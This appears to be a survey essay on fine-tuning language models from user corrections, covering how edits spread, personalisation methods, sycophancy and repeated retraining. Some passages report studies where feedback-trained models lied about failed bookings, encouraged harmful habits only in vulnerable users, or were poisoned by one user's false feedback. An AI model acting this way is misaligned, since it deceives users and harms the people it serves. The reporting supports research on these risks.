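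In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied how far new information spreads by training on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. After learning that people associate joy with the colour vermilion, a model also described polluted water and sand as vermilion. The effect was much weaker on questions about other themes, such as countries or jobs.

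The best predictor was how likely the model found the key word before training. Below a probability of about 1 in 1,000, the word tended to appear in related answers too, and above that it rarely did. Showing the model a text three times, spread out among other training examples, was enough to produce this pattern. In the earlier refund example, the model gave "14" a probability of 10%, far enough above the threshold that this kind of spread would be unlikely. But Sun and colleagues trained on ordinary text, not preference pairs, so they didn't measure what happens to a rejected word like "30".

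They found two remedies that left the original text well learned:

- Rewriting the text so that other words prepare for the surprising one reduced the median leakage by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama. For the shop, this might mean writing "Refunds now take two weeks, so customers wait 14 days".
- Discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes reduced it by 96% in PaLM 2. Sun and colleagues couldn't explain why this works.

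### One simple example for each lesson

*Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a lesson carries over to more complicated text. A model might train on "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis" and then have to complete a paragraph that calls for the capital. Each fact or behaviour had a single training example. The model succeeded if it gave the right capital a probability of at least 20%.

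They also limited the side effects. After training, the model's loss on general text could rise by at most a set fraction. With a limit of 0.01%, training an adapter and a method called sense fine-tuning had these effects on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters:

| Lesson | Success before training | Gain with an adapter | Gain with sense fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 42.8% | 11.1 | 6.4 |
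| Heads of companies | 13.6% | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | 68.9% | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Balancing "he" and "she" for occupations | 13.6% | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| Agreement of rare verbs | 54.5% | 6.2 | 18.1 |
| Recent facts about people and things | 47.8% | −0.3 | −0.6 |

Sense fine-tuning changes a few of the vectors that a much smaller model stores for each word, then adds the resulting change in that model's predictions to GPT-J's predictions. The adapter worked better for simple facts, while sense fine-tuning worked better for grammar and social bias. Neither helped with recent facts, where the training example was a whole paragraph and the test covered details that the paragraph might not contain.

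The verb task is the closest to a small user correction. Its loss compares a correct verb form with an incorrect one, as in "The pilots screen" and "The pilots screens", and the test uses longer sentences. The adapter's gain was 31.7 points when general loss was allowed to rise by up to 0.1%, 6.2 points at 0.01% and 2.0 points at 0.001%. As with C3PO's stricter constraint, protecting the rest of the model more tightly made the lesson carry over less.

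Hewitt and colleagues also wrote texts to catch overgeneralisation, such as a paragraph about a country where the correct continuation is a city other than the capital. In tests on another family of models, Pythia, adapters did considerable damage on the pronoun task, where the model had to stay consistent with a pronoun already used for a person. MEMIT, a method that edits selected weights directly, did the least damage, but its lessons also carried over less. With Pythia 6.9B, its gain on capitals rose from 2.7 to 21.0 points when the researchers marked which words named the subject, but a user's edit doesn't include that marking.

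### Consequences of an edited fact

A model may learn a new fact without learning what follows from it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these consequences "ripple effects" in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six kinds of test. The table shows them for an edit that gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The last column gives scores for AlphaEdit from *SUIT* (2025), which tested this newer editing method on 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects.

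| Test | Example | AlphaEdit's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Nicholas's brother is Prince | 21% |
| A fact about the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings | 48% |
| The subject described, not named | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 0% |
| Another name for the subject | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | 100% |
| Other correct answers | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister | 100% |
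| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is still the same | 60% |

The first four tests check whether the edit has spread far enough, and the last two check whether it has spread too far. AlphaEdit failed both kinds of test. Older methods had also failed both kinds, with average scores of 38% to 66% in Cohen and colleagues' experiments. In GPT-2, these older methods preserved only 34% to 39% of the other facts about the subject, all of which the model had gotten right before the edit.

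When an edited LLaMA model got a ripple question wrong, it gave the old answer in about a fifth of cases. In the rest, it declined to answer or gave a new wrong answer. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing, by 29 points on average for LLaMA.

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) separates two kinds of question because a single average can hide the difference between them. Some ask indirectly for the new fact itself, and a fine-tuned model answered these correctly 81% to 89% of the time. Others use the new fact only as a step toward another answer. For example, a model that learns a woman is now a citizen of Japan may name Japan when asked about her citizenship, but still name her old country's head of state when asked who her country's head of state is. *PropMEND* (2025) also notes that a model can answer some ripple questions, which test what follows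 from an edit, by copying the edited fact.

AlphaEdit has a different weakness because it ties the change to the subject's name. The edit usually doesn't affect answers to questions that describe the subject without naming it, which probably explains the 0% in the table.

Shi traces the failure of fine-tuning to where the model stores the change. The middle layers identify which country the question is about, and later layers produce the words of the answer. Fine-tuning mostly affects the later layers, so the model can output "Japan" while its middle layers still represent the old country. When Shi copied the original model's representation of the new country into the middle layers, accuracy on a fill-in form of these questions rose from 21–28% to about 55%.

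Shi's method, LEGIBLE, trains the model to form that representation itself. A second term keeps the representations of a few other subjects as they were, a purpose similar to that of C3PO's near-scope prompts. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B when it answers without written reasoning. CaKE, a competing method, adds practice questions written by another model.

| Training | New fact used as a step | Similar facts kept | Unrelated facts kept |
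|---|---|---|---|
| None, using the original facts | 54% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on paraphrases | 30% | 42% | 83% |
| CaKE | 27% | 39% | 82% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 66% | 92% |

LEGIBLE reduced both failures at once, so a correction can spread further without more leakage. It still lost a third of the similar facts. The edits were about named people, places and companies, so it isn't clear whether the method would work for a number like 14.

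Another approach is to vary the training text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents about one false fact, including news articles and textbook passages. A model taught that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F used that temperature when writing code for an oven and took it into account when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Direct edits to the weights rarely had such effects, and varied documents spread the fact better than paraphrases did. But the model tended to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations until the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text and put a marker at the start of each generated document.

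Written reasoning may help with the refund date. A model that first writes "refunds take 14 days" only has to count from 1 March. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) found that training a model to think before answering improved its use of fine-tuned facts, especially when a question needed several steps. It also found that adding more varied training examples didn't help with new kinds of knowledge structure. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found more benefit from added examples. Models drew more flexible conclusions from facts in the prompt than from facts learned in fine-tuning, and training on those conclusions narrowed the gap.

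Strict reversals remained hard even when the model thought before answering. In a typical reversal, the model has learned that A is B and must name A when given only B. For example, a shop assistant would face one if a customer asked, "What takes 14 days here?"

### Style, facts, reasoning and rules

Corrections of different kinds have mostly gone through different tests, so the next table combines results from separate models and methods.

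| Type of correction | Where it spread | Where it spread too far | What these studies leave untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | New summaries for simulated users, and new drafts after training on professional writers' edits | Near-scope and out-of-scope prompts after plain DPO | Real users' style edits on near-scope prompts |
| Fact | Rephrased questions reliably, consequences much less so | Related questions and other facts about the subject | Preference pairs in which one fact differs |
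| Reasoning | New maths problems, after critiques of the model's own steps | No measurements | Similar-looking problems that need a different method |
| Rule | New prompts for stated rules, and complex sentences for verb agreement | Sentences that already used a particular pronoun | Rules the model must infer from bare edits |

Many of the rules in Stephan and colleagues' experiment concern style, such as using more metaphors or less aggressive speech, so style and rules overlap. Feedback on style and rules spread easily in both directions, perhaps because almost any answer can be shorter or more polite. Models more often failed to apply a new fact to its consequences, since a new fact is relevant to far fewer answers.

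The evidence on reasoning is the weakest. It comes from the small maths experiment with model-written critiques, which did not test the model on any problems where the corrected step would have been a mistake.

A rule can also spread too far when every pair favours making a change, as in the grammar experiment that used writers' uncorrected sentences as the rejected responses. Training on a log of corrections carries the same risk if the log leaves out the drafts that users accepted.

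### A test set for both failures

Existing benchmarks already have parts of a suitable test. *OP-Bench* (2026) separates questions that have nothing to do with a user's preferences from "baiting" ones that only seem related. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements, checks each edit against ten similar scenarios where the old judgement should still apply. For the refund correction, the test could look like this:

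| Part | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| In scope, restated | I posted the shoes on Monday. When will I see my money? | 14 days after the shop receives them |
| In scope, derived | You received my return on 1 March. When will I be repaid at the latest? | 15 March |
| Near scope | How long is the warranty on these headphones? | 30 days, as before |
| Out of scope | Write a thank-you note to a supplier. | No meaningful change |

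The near-scope part should include kinds of questions that training didn't cover. If the shop trained on warranty questions to mark the boundary, it could test on exchanges or gift cards. An employee should decide on the expected answers, preferably by looking at contrasting cases. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people gave feedback to a game-playing program. The resulting updates helped in 74% of comparisons on the board where the person had given the feedback, but in 65% of those across boards. People who saw contrasting boards were better at judging whether an update had helped overall.

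The shop should report the four scores separately. In this invented example, two models fail in opposite ways but have almost the same average:

| Model | Restated | Derived | Near scope | Out of scope | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction spread too little | 95% | 15% | 96% | 97% | 76% |
| Correction spread too far | 98% | 70% | 45% | 95% | 77% |

Two baselines from the original model make the scores easier to interpret. Running it twice on the out-of-scope prompts shows how much its answers vary without training on the corrections. Running it on the derived questions with the refund policy in the prompt shows how many it can answer when it has the right fact, so the shop doesn't blame the training for the model's poor arithmetic.

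The near-scope part needs the most prompts, because even rare errors there matter when thousands of customers ask about warranties. If none of 100 near-scope answers is wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

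## What goes wrong when the corrections come from one user?

The scope of a correction includes people as well as prompts. If one employee makes all the corrections, a model can pick up that employee's habits and mistakes along with the refund policy. This can go wrong in four ways:

- There are too few pairs. An employee fixes four replies and happens to shorten all of them, and the model starts leaving out the return address.
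- The model learns taste as if it were correctness. An employee who dislikes cautious wording changes "should arrive on Friday" to "will arrive on Friday", and the model starts promising delivery dates that the shop can't guarantee.
- The user is wrong. An employee who misremembers the policy changes a correct 14 days to 30.
- The correction changes a model that others share. The company that supplies the assistant trains it on this shop's 14 days, and customers of another shop, which takes 30, get the wrong answer.

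### Accidental patterns in four pairs

Suppose a correction can differ from its draft in 20 unrelated ways, such as being longer or shorter, and each difference is equally likely to go in either direction. With four pairs, each difference has a 1 in 8 chance of going the same way every time, so two or three of the 20 will look like firm preferences by accident. With 20 pairs, the chance for each difference falls to about 1 in 500,000.

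DPO doesn't distinguish accidental patterns in a user's corrections from intended ones. If every pair favours the shorter text, the loss keeps falling as the margin between the preferred and rejected replies grows, so the data doesn't indicate when a reply is short enough.

A model can take a user's preference further than the user wants. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used summaries of Reddit posts that ten annotators had compared, but replaced their choices with simulated ones, so that seven annotators always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. A model trained to tell the annotators apart wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three, although the training data contained no empty summaries. The researchers had predicted this, because an empty text is the shortest possible, but no real user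 who trims summaries wants an empty one.

Training for too long on a small set also makes a model fit the examples too closely. *Aplaud* (2026), which tunes models for individual users, reports that training for ten passes through the data instead of five lowered accuracy slightly, from 78.6% to 76.9% on one dataset and from 65.4% to 64.3% on another.

### Learning a person's style from seven texts

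Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, tried to teach a model one person's writing from fewer than ten texts. Their method, DITTO, accepts edited drafts as well as texts written from scratch, and generates its own rejected responses:

1. Train the model briefly with SFT on the person's texts, and keep a frozen copy as the reference model.
2. Have the current model write several answers to each of the same prompts.
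3. Form pairs in which the person's text is preferred to the model's answers from this round and earlier ones. In a few pairs, prefer a later answer by the model to an earlier one.
4. Train on these pairs with DPO, then go back to step 2.

In each batch, 70% of the pairs compare the person's text with the model's newest answers, 20% compare it with older answers, and 10% compare the model's answers with each other. Seven texts with ten answers each make 70 pairs in one round. Only seven texts serve as preferred answers in those pairs, so the extra pairs give the model more examples of what to avoid but no more of what the person would write.

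The main test used 20 authors, of whom ten came from a collection of emails and blog posts and ten were journalists. Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate Mistral 7B adapter for each author on seven of that author's texts. GPT-4 then judged which of two new texts was closer to the author's writing.

They also ran a study with 16 people, many of them PhD students who were used to prompting. Each participant chose four email-writing tasks and wrote two emails for each of two of them. Participants could start from a GPT-4 draft and typically changed nearly half of it. They then compared the emails that the methods produced for the other two tasks, without knowing which method had produced each email. The table shows the share of comparisons that each method won.

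| Method | Emails and blog posts, judged by GPT-4 | News articles, judged by GPT-4 | New emails, judged by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without examples | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4 with the person's texts in the prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the participant wrote | – | – | 46.9% |
| Mistral with the person's texts in the prompt | 46.9% | 40.4% | – |
| SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
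| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |

This is good evidence for the second level of carry-over, to new inputs from the same user. It is weaker evidence about using corrections as preference pairs, because DITTO took its rejected texts from Mistral instead of using the GPT-4 drafts that participants had edited.

Shaikh and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. On the emails and blog posts, the full method won 70.1% of comparisons in this test. Without the older answers it won 63.6%, and when the model wrote all its answers at the start it won 57.3%. Replacing the reference model with the latest version in every round lowered the win rate the most, to 45.8%. Performance also fell after more than six rounds, probably because the model had begun to overfit.

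Fresh answers may matter less in other methods. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) also used users' texts as the preferred answers and sampled model outputs as the rejected ones, but found no clear advantage in sampling fresh ones for each pass through the data.

A few texts by a user can be as useful as many ratings. One person labelled 500 pairs of Mistral's answers, and DPO on those pairs did worse than DITTO with four of that person's texts. The benefit of each extra text shrinks quickly, though. Three texts improved results by 11.9% over one text, and seven by 15.4%.

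A later prompting method, used with GPT-4o or Claude 3 Sonnet, won an average of 76.6% of comparisons against DITTO. *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which puts an author's texts in the prompt, together with the model's failed attempts and explanations of how their style differed from the author's.

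But DITTO was again running on the much weaker Mistral 7B. With only the author's texts in its prompt, Claude beat DITTO in 74.0% of comparisons on emails and essays and 86.5% on news. Most of Claude's lead therefore came from the stronger model, not from the explanations. Shaikh and colleagues compared training with prompting more fairly by using Mistral for both, and it did far better with DITTO than with the same texts in its prompt. A company with access to a stronger model may still get better emails by prompting it than by training a small one.

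### Borrowing from other users

Four corrections reveal little about an employee, but hundreds of other employees may have similar habits. Li and colleagues use this in personalised DPO. The model receives a learned set of numbers for each user, placed before the prompt like a few extra words. In the simplest version, these numbers have two parts:

numbers for user i = shared part + offset for user i

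Everyone's pairs train the model and the shared part, while the offset comes only from the user's own pairs. Each pair contributes to the loss twice:

loss = α × DPO loss with the user's numbers + (1 − α) × DPO loss with the shared part alone

The second term gives a new user, who has no offset yet, a reasonable model to start from. Another version describes each user as a mixture of 10 or 100 common types, so one user's pairs also help train the model for users with similar tastes.

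Ordinary DPO has no such offset and works like a vote. If seven of ten employees prefer "Hello" and three prefer "Hi" for the same email, the model learns a 70% preference for "Hello". A small β then exaggerates this preference, so the three employees almost never get the greeting they want.

Li and colleagues tested personalised DPO on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries. Ordinary DPO and personalised DPO both received the users' written descriptions of themselves. GPT-4o played each user and chose between the answers, and personalised DPO won 62% to 66% of the time. The test had only 76 samples from 20 users, and ties counted as wins for both sides.

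A version without the written descriptions won 51% of comparisons for the same 20 users and 65% for a larger group of 70, so the result depends heavily on who is in the sample. The Reddit experiment also didn't test how the method works with scarce data, because it used the ten annotators who had made the most comparisons.

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), short for few-shot preference optimisation, is designed for new users who have given few examples. During training, the prompt contains a few of one user's choices, and the model must predict that user's preference on another question. By repeating this across many users, the model learns to infer a user's taste from a few choices. A new user's choices go into the prompt and don't change the weights, so the model can't overfit to them in training.

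Training used up to 1,500 synthetic users. Singh and colleagues found that these users had to be varied but also consistent. When a user's description didn't settle a preference, GPT-4o picked an answer and added a detail to the description so that it would choose the same way next time.

FSPO beat the untrained Llama 3.2 3B in 82.6% of comparisons on questions and synthetic users held out from training. IPO without personalisation won 72.4%, so a large part of the improvement did not come from adapting to individual users. When FSPO wrote a description of the user before answering, it won 90.3%, close to the 90.9% for a model given the true description.

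Fifty real people then stated some preferences and compared answers to 11 questions. They chose FSPO's answer over the untrained model's 68% of the time, and over an SFT model's 72%. This is the best evidence here that lessons from synthetic users carry over to real ones. However, the participants didn't compare FSPO with the IPO model, a comparison that would have shown how much they gained from personalisation. They also chose between finished answers rather than correcting them.

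### Approval in place of correctness

DITTO, personalised DPO and FSPO all aim to produce text that a user likes, and their main tests measured style or preference, not accuracy. That aim is enough when a user edits a greeting, but when the edit changes a delivery date, training also has to account for whether it expressed a taste or fixed an error, which a preference pair doesn't record.

Ratings have the same weakness, because people like both agreement and accuracy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports how often people preferred the more agreeable of two responses in three public datasets. In HH-RLHF, where paid workers played the user, the preferred response was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The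 gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

A more worrying result for a log from ordinary users comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions. When the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators from five countries to study diverse values, it was 2.3 points against agreement. The datasets contain different conversations, but the people comparing the answers and the instructions they get probably matter too.

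OpenAI saw the effect of user ratings in a product when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users when it shouldn't have. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably amplified the problem, but it didn't measure their effect separately. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much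 attention to short-term feedback.

The tests before release did not stop the update. A trial with a small number of users went well, unsurprisingly, since the trial partly relied on the same kind of rating as the training. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It has since added a sycophancy test.

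*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied a more extreme form of this problem with simulated users. In each round, the users talked to the latest model and rated it, and the researchers trained it on the ratings with KTO. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to report a successful booking.

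In another setting, the model talked to people about personal problems. Most of them rewarded sound advice, but 2% rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. The model learned to recognise that 2% from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful habits only in them. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

The remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety data didn't help much in the second setting, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove bad conversations from the training data often reduced the harm. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them instead.

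This is less of a risk with a fixed log of corrections, because the model learns from texts the user wrote and doesn't search for new ways to win approval. The risk returns if a developer rewards the model for drafts that the user edits less. A draft with a wrong refund period then goes unpenalized if the employee doesn't notice the mistake, while an honest "I'm not sure, please check the policy" is penalized every time because the employee has to edit it.

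### The user's own mistakes

DITTO treats the user's text as better than anything the model writes. If that text contains the wrong refund period, every new round of pairs repeats the mistake. More corrections from the same employee won't help, since someone who misremembers the policy will probably make the same mistake each time.

A model may also adopt a user's false beliefs without any training on corrections. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages that invited inappropriate agreement and tested 14 models on them. Putting a matching user profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised it, even when the conversation was another person's.

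*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found less cause for concern on factual questions. When a user pushed a wrong answer, personal context did not make eight of the nine models agree more often. The results may differ because the messages in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study also covered morals and people's views of themselves, where agreeing is easier.

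Both studies changed the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) notes that little is known about the separate effects of system prompts, stored profiles and training. An obvious missing experiment is to train a model on one user's corrections, some of them wrong, and measure how often it then accepts that user's other false claims.

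### One user's claim in everyone's answers

A mistake does more damage when the company supplying the assistant trains one model on all its customers' feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one user who can only send prompts and rate answers can plant a false claim that the model then repeats to others. In the main experiment, false feedback made up a tenth of the training data, and the model went from choosing a false claim about an invented animal on 5% of multiple-choice questions to choosing it on 65%. Its general test scores hardly changed, so a routine check would have missed the problem.

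In these experiments, honest feedback from other users mostly didn't offset a few false ratings, though many vendors would expect it to. The effect of the false ratings depended more on their number than on their share of the data, perhaps because ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and so doesn't counteract the false claim.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With ordinary amounts of false feedback, the model went back to its original answers about the invented animal and about false financial news. The effect was also much weaker with DPO than with KTO, at about 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers, although Hillel and colleagues call the results comparable. They used models with about 7 billion parameters and tested no defences.

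Corrections give a user more control than ratings do, because the user writes the chosen response. When Hillel and colleagues put false answers directly into the training data, the model repeated them in 93% of open answers. A supplier that trains on corrections therefore has more reason to check them than one that collects only ratings. An employee's honest mistake could also spread in the same way as a deliberate falsehood.

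*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a DPO experiment in which a tenth of the preference pairs favoured an unwanted opinion. The models learned to prefer the unwanted response in nearly all of those pairs, but expressed the opinion much less reliably on new prompts. This is somewhat reassuring because incomplete carry-over limits the harm from a wrong correction, though it is a drawback when the correction is right.

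### Separate adapters and their sum

Keeping each user's changes in a separate adapter is the most direct way to protect other users. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which developers tune one model for the task and then fit a small adapter for each user on top. For a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights, a LoRA adapter of rank 64 stores two thin matrices with 524,288 numbers in total, about 3% of the layer, and this size shrinks in proportion to the rank.

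An adapter is also easy to switch off. Models trained with DITTO often lost the ability to program, and some answered requests for code with "I have no idea how to write code." Shaikh and colleagues avoided this problem entirely by sending coding requests to the original model and using the adapter only for the person's writing.

But a private adapter doesn't correct anyone's mistakes. If the employee who misremembers the policy has one, the shop's customers still get the wrong refund period whenever that employee's assistant drafts the reply. Williams and colleagues also expect, though they didn't test it, that user-specific adapters would make targeted flattery and manipulation worse, because each model would fit one person's weaknesses more closely.

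Stephan and colleagues tested whether adapters trained on different pieces of feedback can be combined. They trained one adapter on each of 20 of their pieces of feedback, then added the adapters together in ten pairs. The combined models followed both pieces of feedback almost as well as models with a single adapter, and answers to prompts where the feedback didn't apply changed no more than they had with one adapter.

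This is promising, but each adapter held one stated rule, not one user's habits, and the researchers never combined more than two. If one employee's adapter pushes the model towards 14 days and another's towards 30, the two changes might cancel out, or the model might give a number that neither employee wrote. It would be more sensible to keep checked facts in one shared adapter and add a private adapter for each employee's style, but I know of no experiment that has tested this.

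### Matching remedies to problems

Only some of the common remedies have direct evidence behind them.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping training early | Too few pairs | Tested. Longer training reduced accuracy in *Aplaud*, and DITTO got worse after more than six rounds |
| Stronger pull to the reference model | Too few pairs, and tastes taken to extremes | Partly tested. DITTO needed a fixed reference model, but that comparison didn't vary the strength of the pull |
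| Learning from other users | Too few pairs | Tested with 50 people for FSPO, and with GPT-4o as the judge for personalised DPO |
| A separate adapter for each user | One user's taste or mistakes reaching others | Tested for learning style, but not for containing mistakes |
| Agreement among several users | Mistakes, and changes to a shared model | No published test that I know of |
| Checking facts before training | Mistakes | Tested by Jeong and colleagues on clinical summaries, with edits written by a model |

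Raising β keeps the model close to the reference model more reliably with IPO than with DPO. Going from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers IPO's target margin from 5 to 1, so the odds of the preferred text against the rejected one grow by a factor of about 2.7 instead of 148. The smaller change would suit a taste inferred from four emails, but it might be too weak to replace a wrong refund period.

Requiring agreement among users, by contrast, suits facts better than tastes. If each employee enters a wrong period in 5% of corrections and their mistakes are independent, two employees will both be wrong in only 0.25% of cases, and they will agree on the same wrong period even less often. This protection disappears if both learned the policy from the same outdated leaflet, or if one person controls both accounts. Requiring agreement can also block a correct change that only a specialist knows about. For matters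 of taste, it brings back the majority vote that personalised DPO is meant to avoid.

The shop could therefore have a second person confirm any change to a refund period, or check it against the written policy, before it reaches the shared model. It could still let each employee choose their own greeting.

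## What happens when correction and retraining are repeated for months?

Repeated training can undo its own gains. The longest test so far is in Kongsilp's *Learning through Discernment* (2026), where small models trained every night on their own work. When the models themselves chose which attempts to learn from, they improved for about a week, then declined, and after a year they were on average worse than before any training. A model that learned only from attempts that had actually succeeded kept its gains all year. The test used simulated users, and there seems to be no comparable test with corrections written by people.

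### What changes after the first round

Suppose the shop retrains its assistant every month. In February, employees correct drafts written by the model trained on January's corrections. If that model no longer makes the 30-day mistake, the new log contains other mistakes, including any that the training introduced.

Preference pairs made in January become less useful as the model is retrained, because the newer model would rarely write their rejected drafts. Training the model to make an already unlikely text even less likely mostly shifts probability among other answers. Dhaipule and colleagues also found that corrections to an older translation system's output were poor examples for a better system to imitate.

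The reference model usually changes too. If each round uses the latest model as its reference, the penalty limits how far the model drifts in one round but not over a year. Changing the reference also restores the effect of old pairs. By the end of January's training, the refund pair may have such a large margin that it hardly affects the weights. If February's training measures the same pair against January's model, the margin starts at 0 and the pair affects the weights as strongly as it did at first.

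Later training can also erase earlier lessons. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one kind of preference and then on another, using a new reference model for the second round. They always measured the margin against the original model. The table shows how the second round changed the margin for the first preference.

| Dataset | First round | Second round | Change in the first margin |
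|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | −69% |
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | −24% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | −22% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | −7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | +20% |

In the worst case, the share of pairs for which the model had moved towards the preferred response fell from 66.1% to 55.4%. An untrained model scores 50%. The second round's gradients were almost at right angles to the first preference's, so the two weren't directly opposed. Bhandari and colleagues think the model more likely drifted. A round about delivery charges could therefore weaken the 14-day answer without mentioning refunds.

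Finally, mistakes in the data can grow with each round of retraining. If a wrong answer gets into January's training data, the new model gives it more often. An employee in a hurry approves some of those drafts, and they enter February's log as accepted text.

### A year of nightly training

Kongsilp ran this loop 127 times, for between 6 days and a year, with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model reads a request, searches and buys a product. One day went as follows:

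1. The model attempts 30 shopping tasks, and a simulated user reacts to each result.
2. A judge decides which attempts were good enough to learn from.
3. If the judge rejects an attempt, the model gets the user's comment and a short hint and tries once more. If the judge accepts the second attempt, it becomes the chosen response in a preference pair and the first becomes the rejected one.
4. At night, an adapter trains with SFT on the accepted attempts and with DPO on the pairs. Training also includes the 150 most recent examples and the 150 most recent pairs. The reference is that morning's model.
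5. The next morning, the model takes a test of 50 other shopping tasks, scored from 0 to 100 by how well each purchase matches the request.

The runs differed mainly in the judge. One judge had access to the true outcome, which no deployed system would have. Another always followed the verdict the simulated user meant to give. In other runs, the model judged itself, using either its own steps alone or both its steps and the user's words.

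The last kind of judge was a separate small model that read only the user's reaction, not the work. Kongsilp built three versions. The first learned from satisfaction labels on real chats, and the second from a larger model's labels, which covered sarcasm and polite disappointment. The third checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result before scoring it.

The table shows average test scores after 14 days. Without training, the model scored about 14.

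| Judge | Simulated user | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Plain | 63 |
| User's intended verdict | Plain | 42 |
| The model alone | Plain | 27 |
| The model, with the user's words | Plain | 23 |
| Reaction reader, version 1 | Plain | 40 |
| Reaction reader, version 2 | Realistic | 23 |
| Reaction reader, version 3 | Realistic | 45 |

Both users sometimes stayed silent. When they did reply, the plain user gave one fixed kind of sentence for each outcome, while the realistic user could also give up politely, answer vaguely or move on to its next request, so the table doesn't compare the three readers fairly. When the true outcome was used for judging, the score was 62 or 63 with either user.

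Self-judging worked at first. On day 7, the models that judged alone averaged 55, compared with 62 for those that learned from the true outcome, but by day 14 every self-judging run had fallen. Kongsilp then let five models judge themselves with the user's words for a year. They peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to their starting level of 15 by day 14 and finished the year at 5, with three of the five at zero. A single run that learned from the true outcome stayed between 55 and 64 from the second week on. Three other adapter designs, including ones that froze earlier adapters to protect old learning, didn't prevent the decline.

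### Thanks for a failed attempt

With the second reader, two of the five runs reached 55 and 57. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. That night, each of the three had learned from one to three failed attempts that had received polite replies. In one, the user wanted loafers in size 6.5 and the model bought nothing. The user wrote, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave this reply the top score with 92% confidence, so the model learned to imitate the failed attempt.

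A few bad examples did so much damage because there were few other examples. In runs with a reaction reader, the model learned from at most six attempts on the first night. Once a model stops buying anything, all its attempts fail, and any polite reaction to one of them adds another bad example.

On 2,622 recorded reactions, the third reader mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the second. Four of its five runs were at 53 to 60 on day 14. The fifth fell to zero after learning from a single give-up on the first night.

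The test was a little easier than it looks, because Kongsilp built the third reader after seeing the second one fail, and the guide for labelling the third reader's training data included a reply almost identical to the one about the loafers.

Unchanged drafts in the shop's log pose a similar problem, because some of them are failures that nobody checked.

### Good examples that were too few

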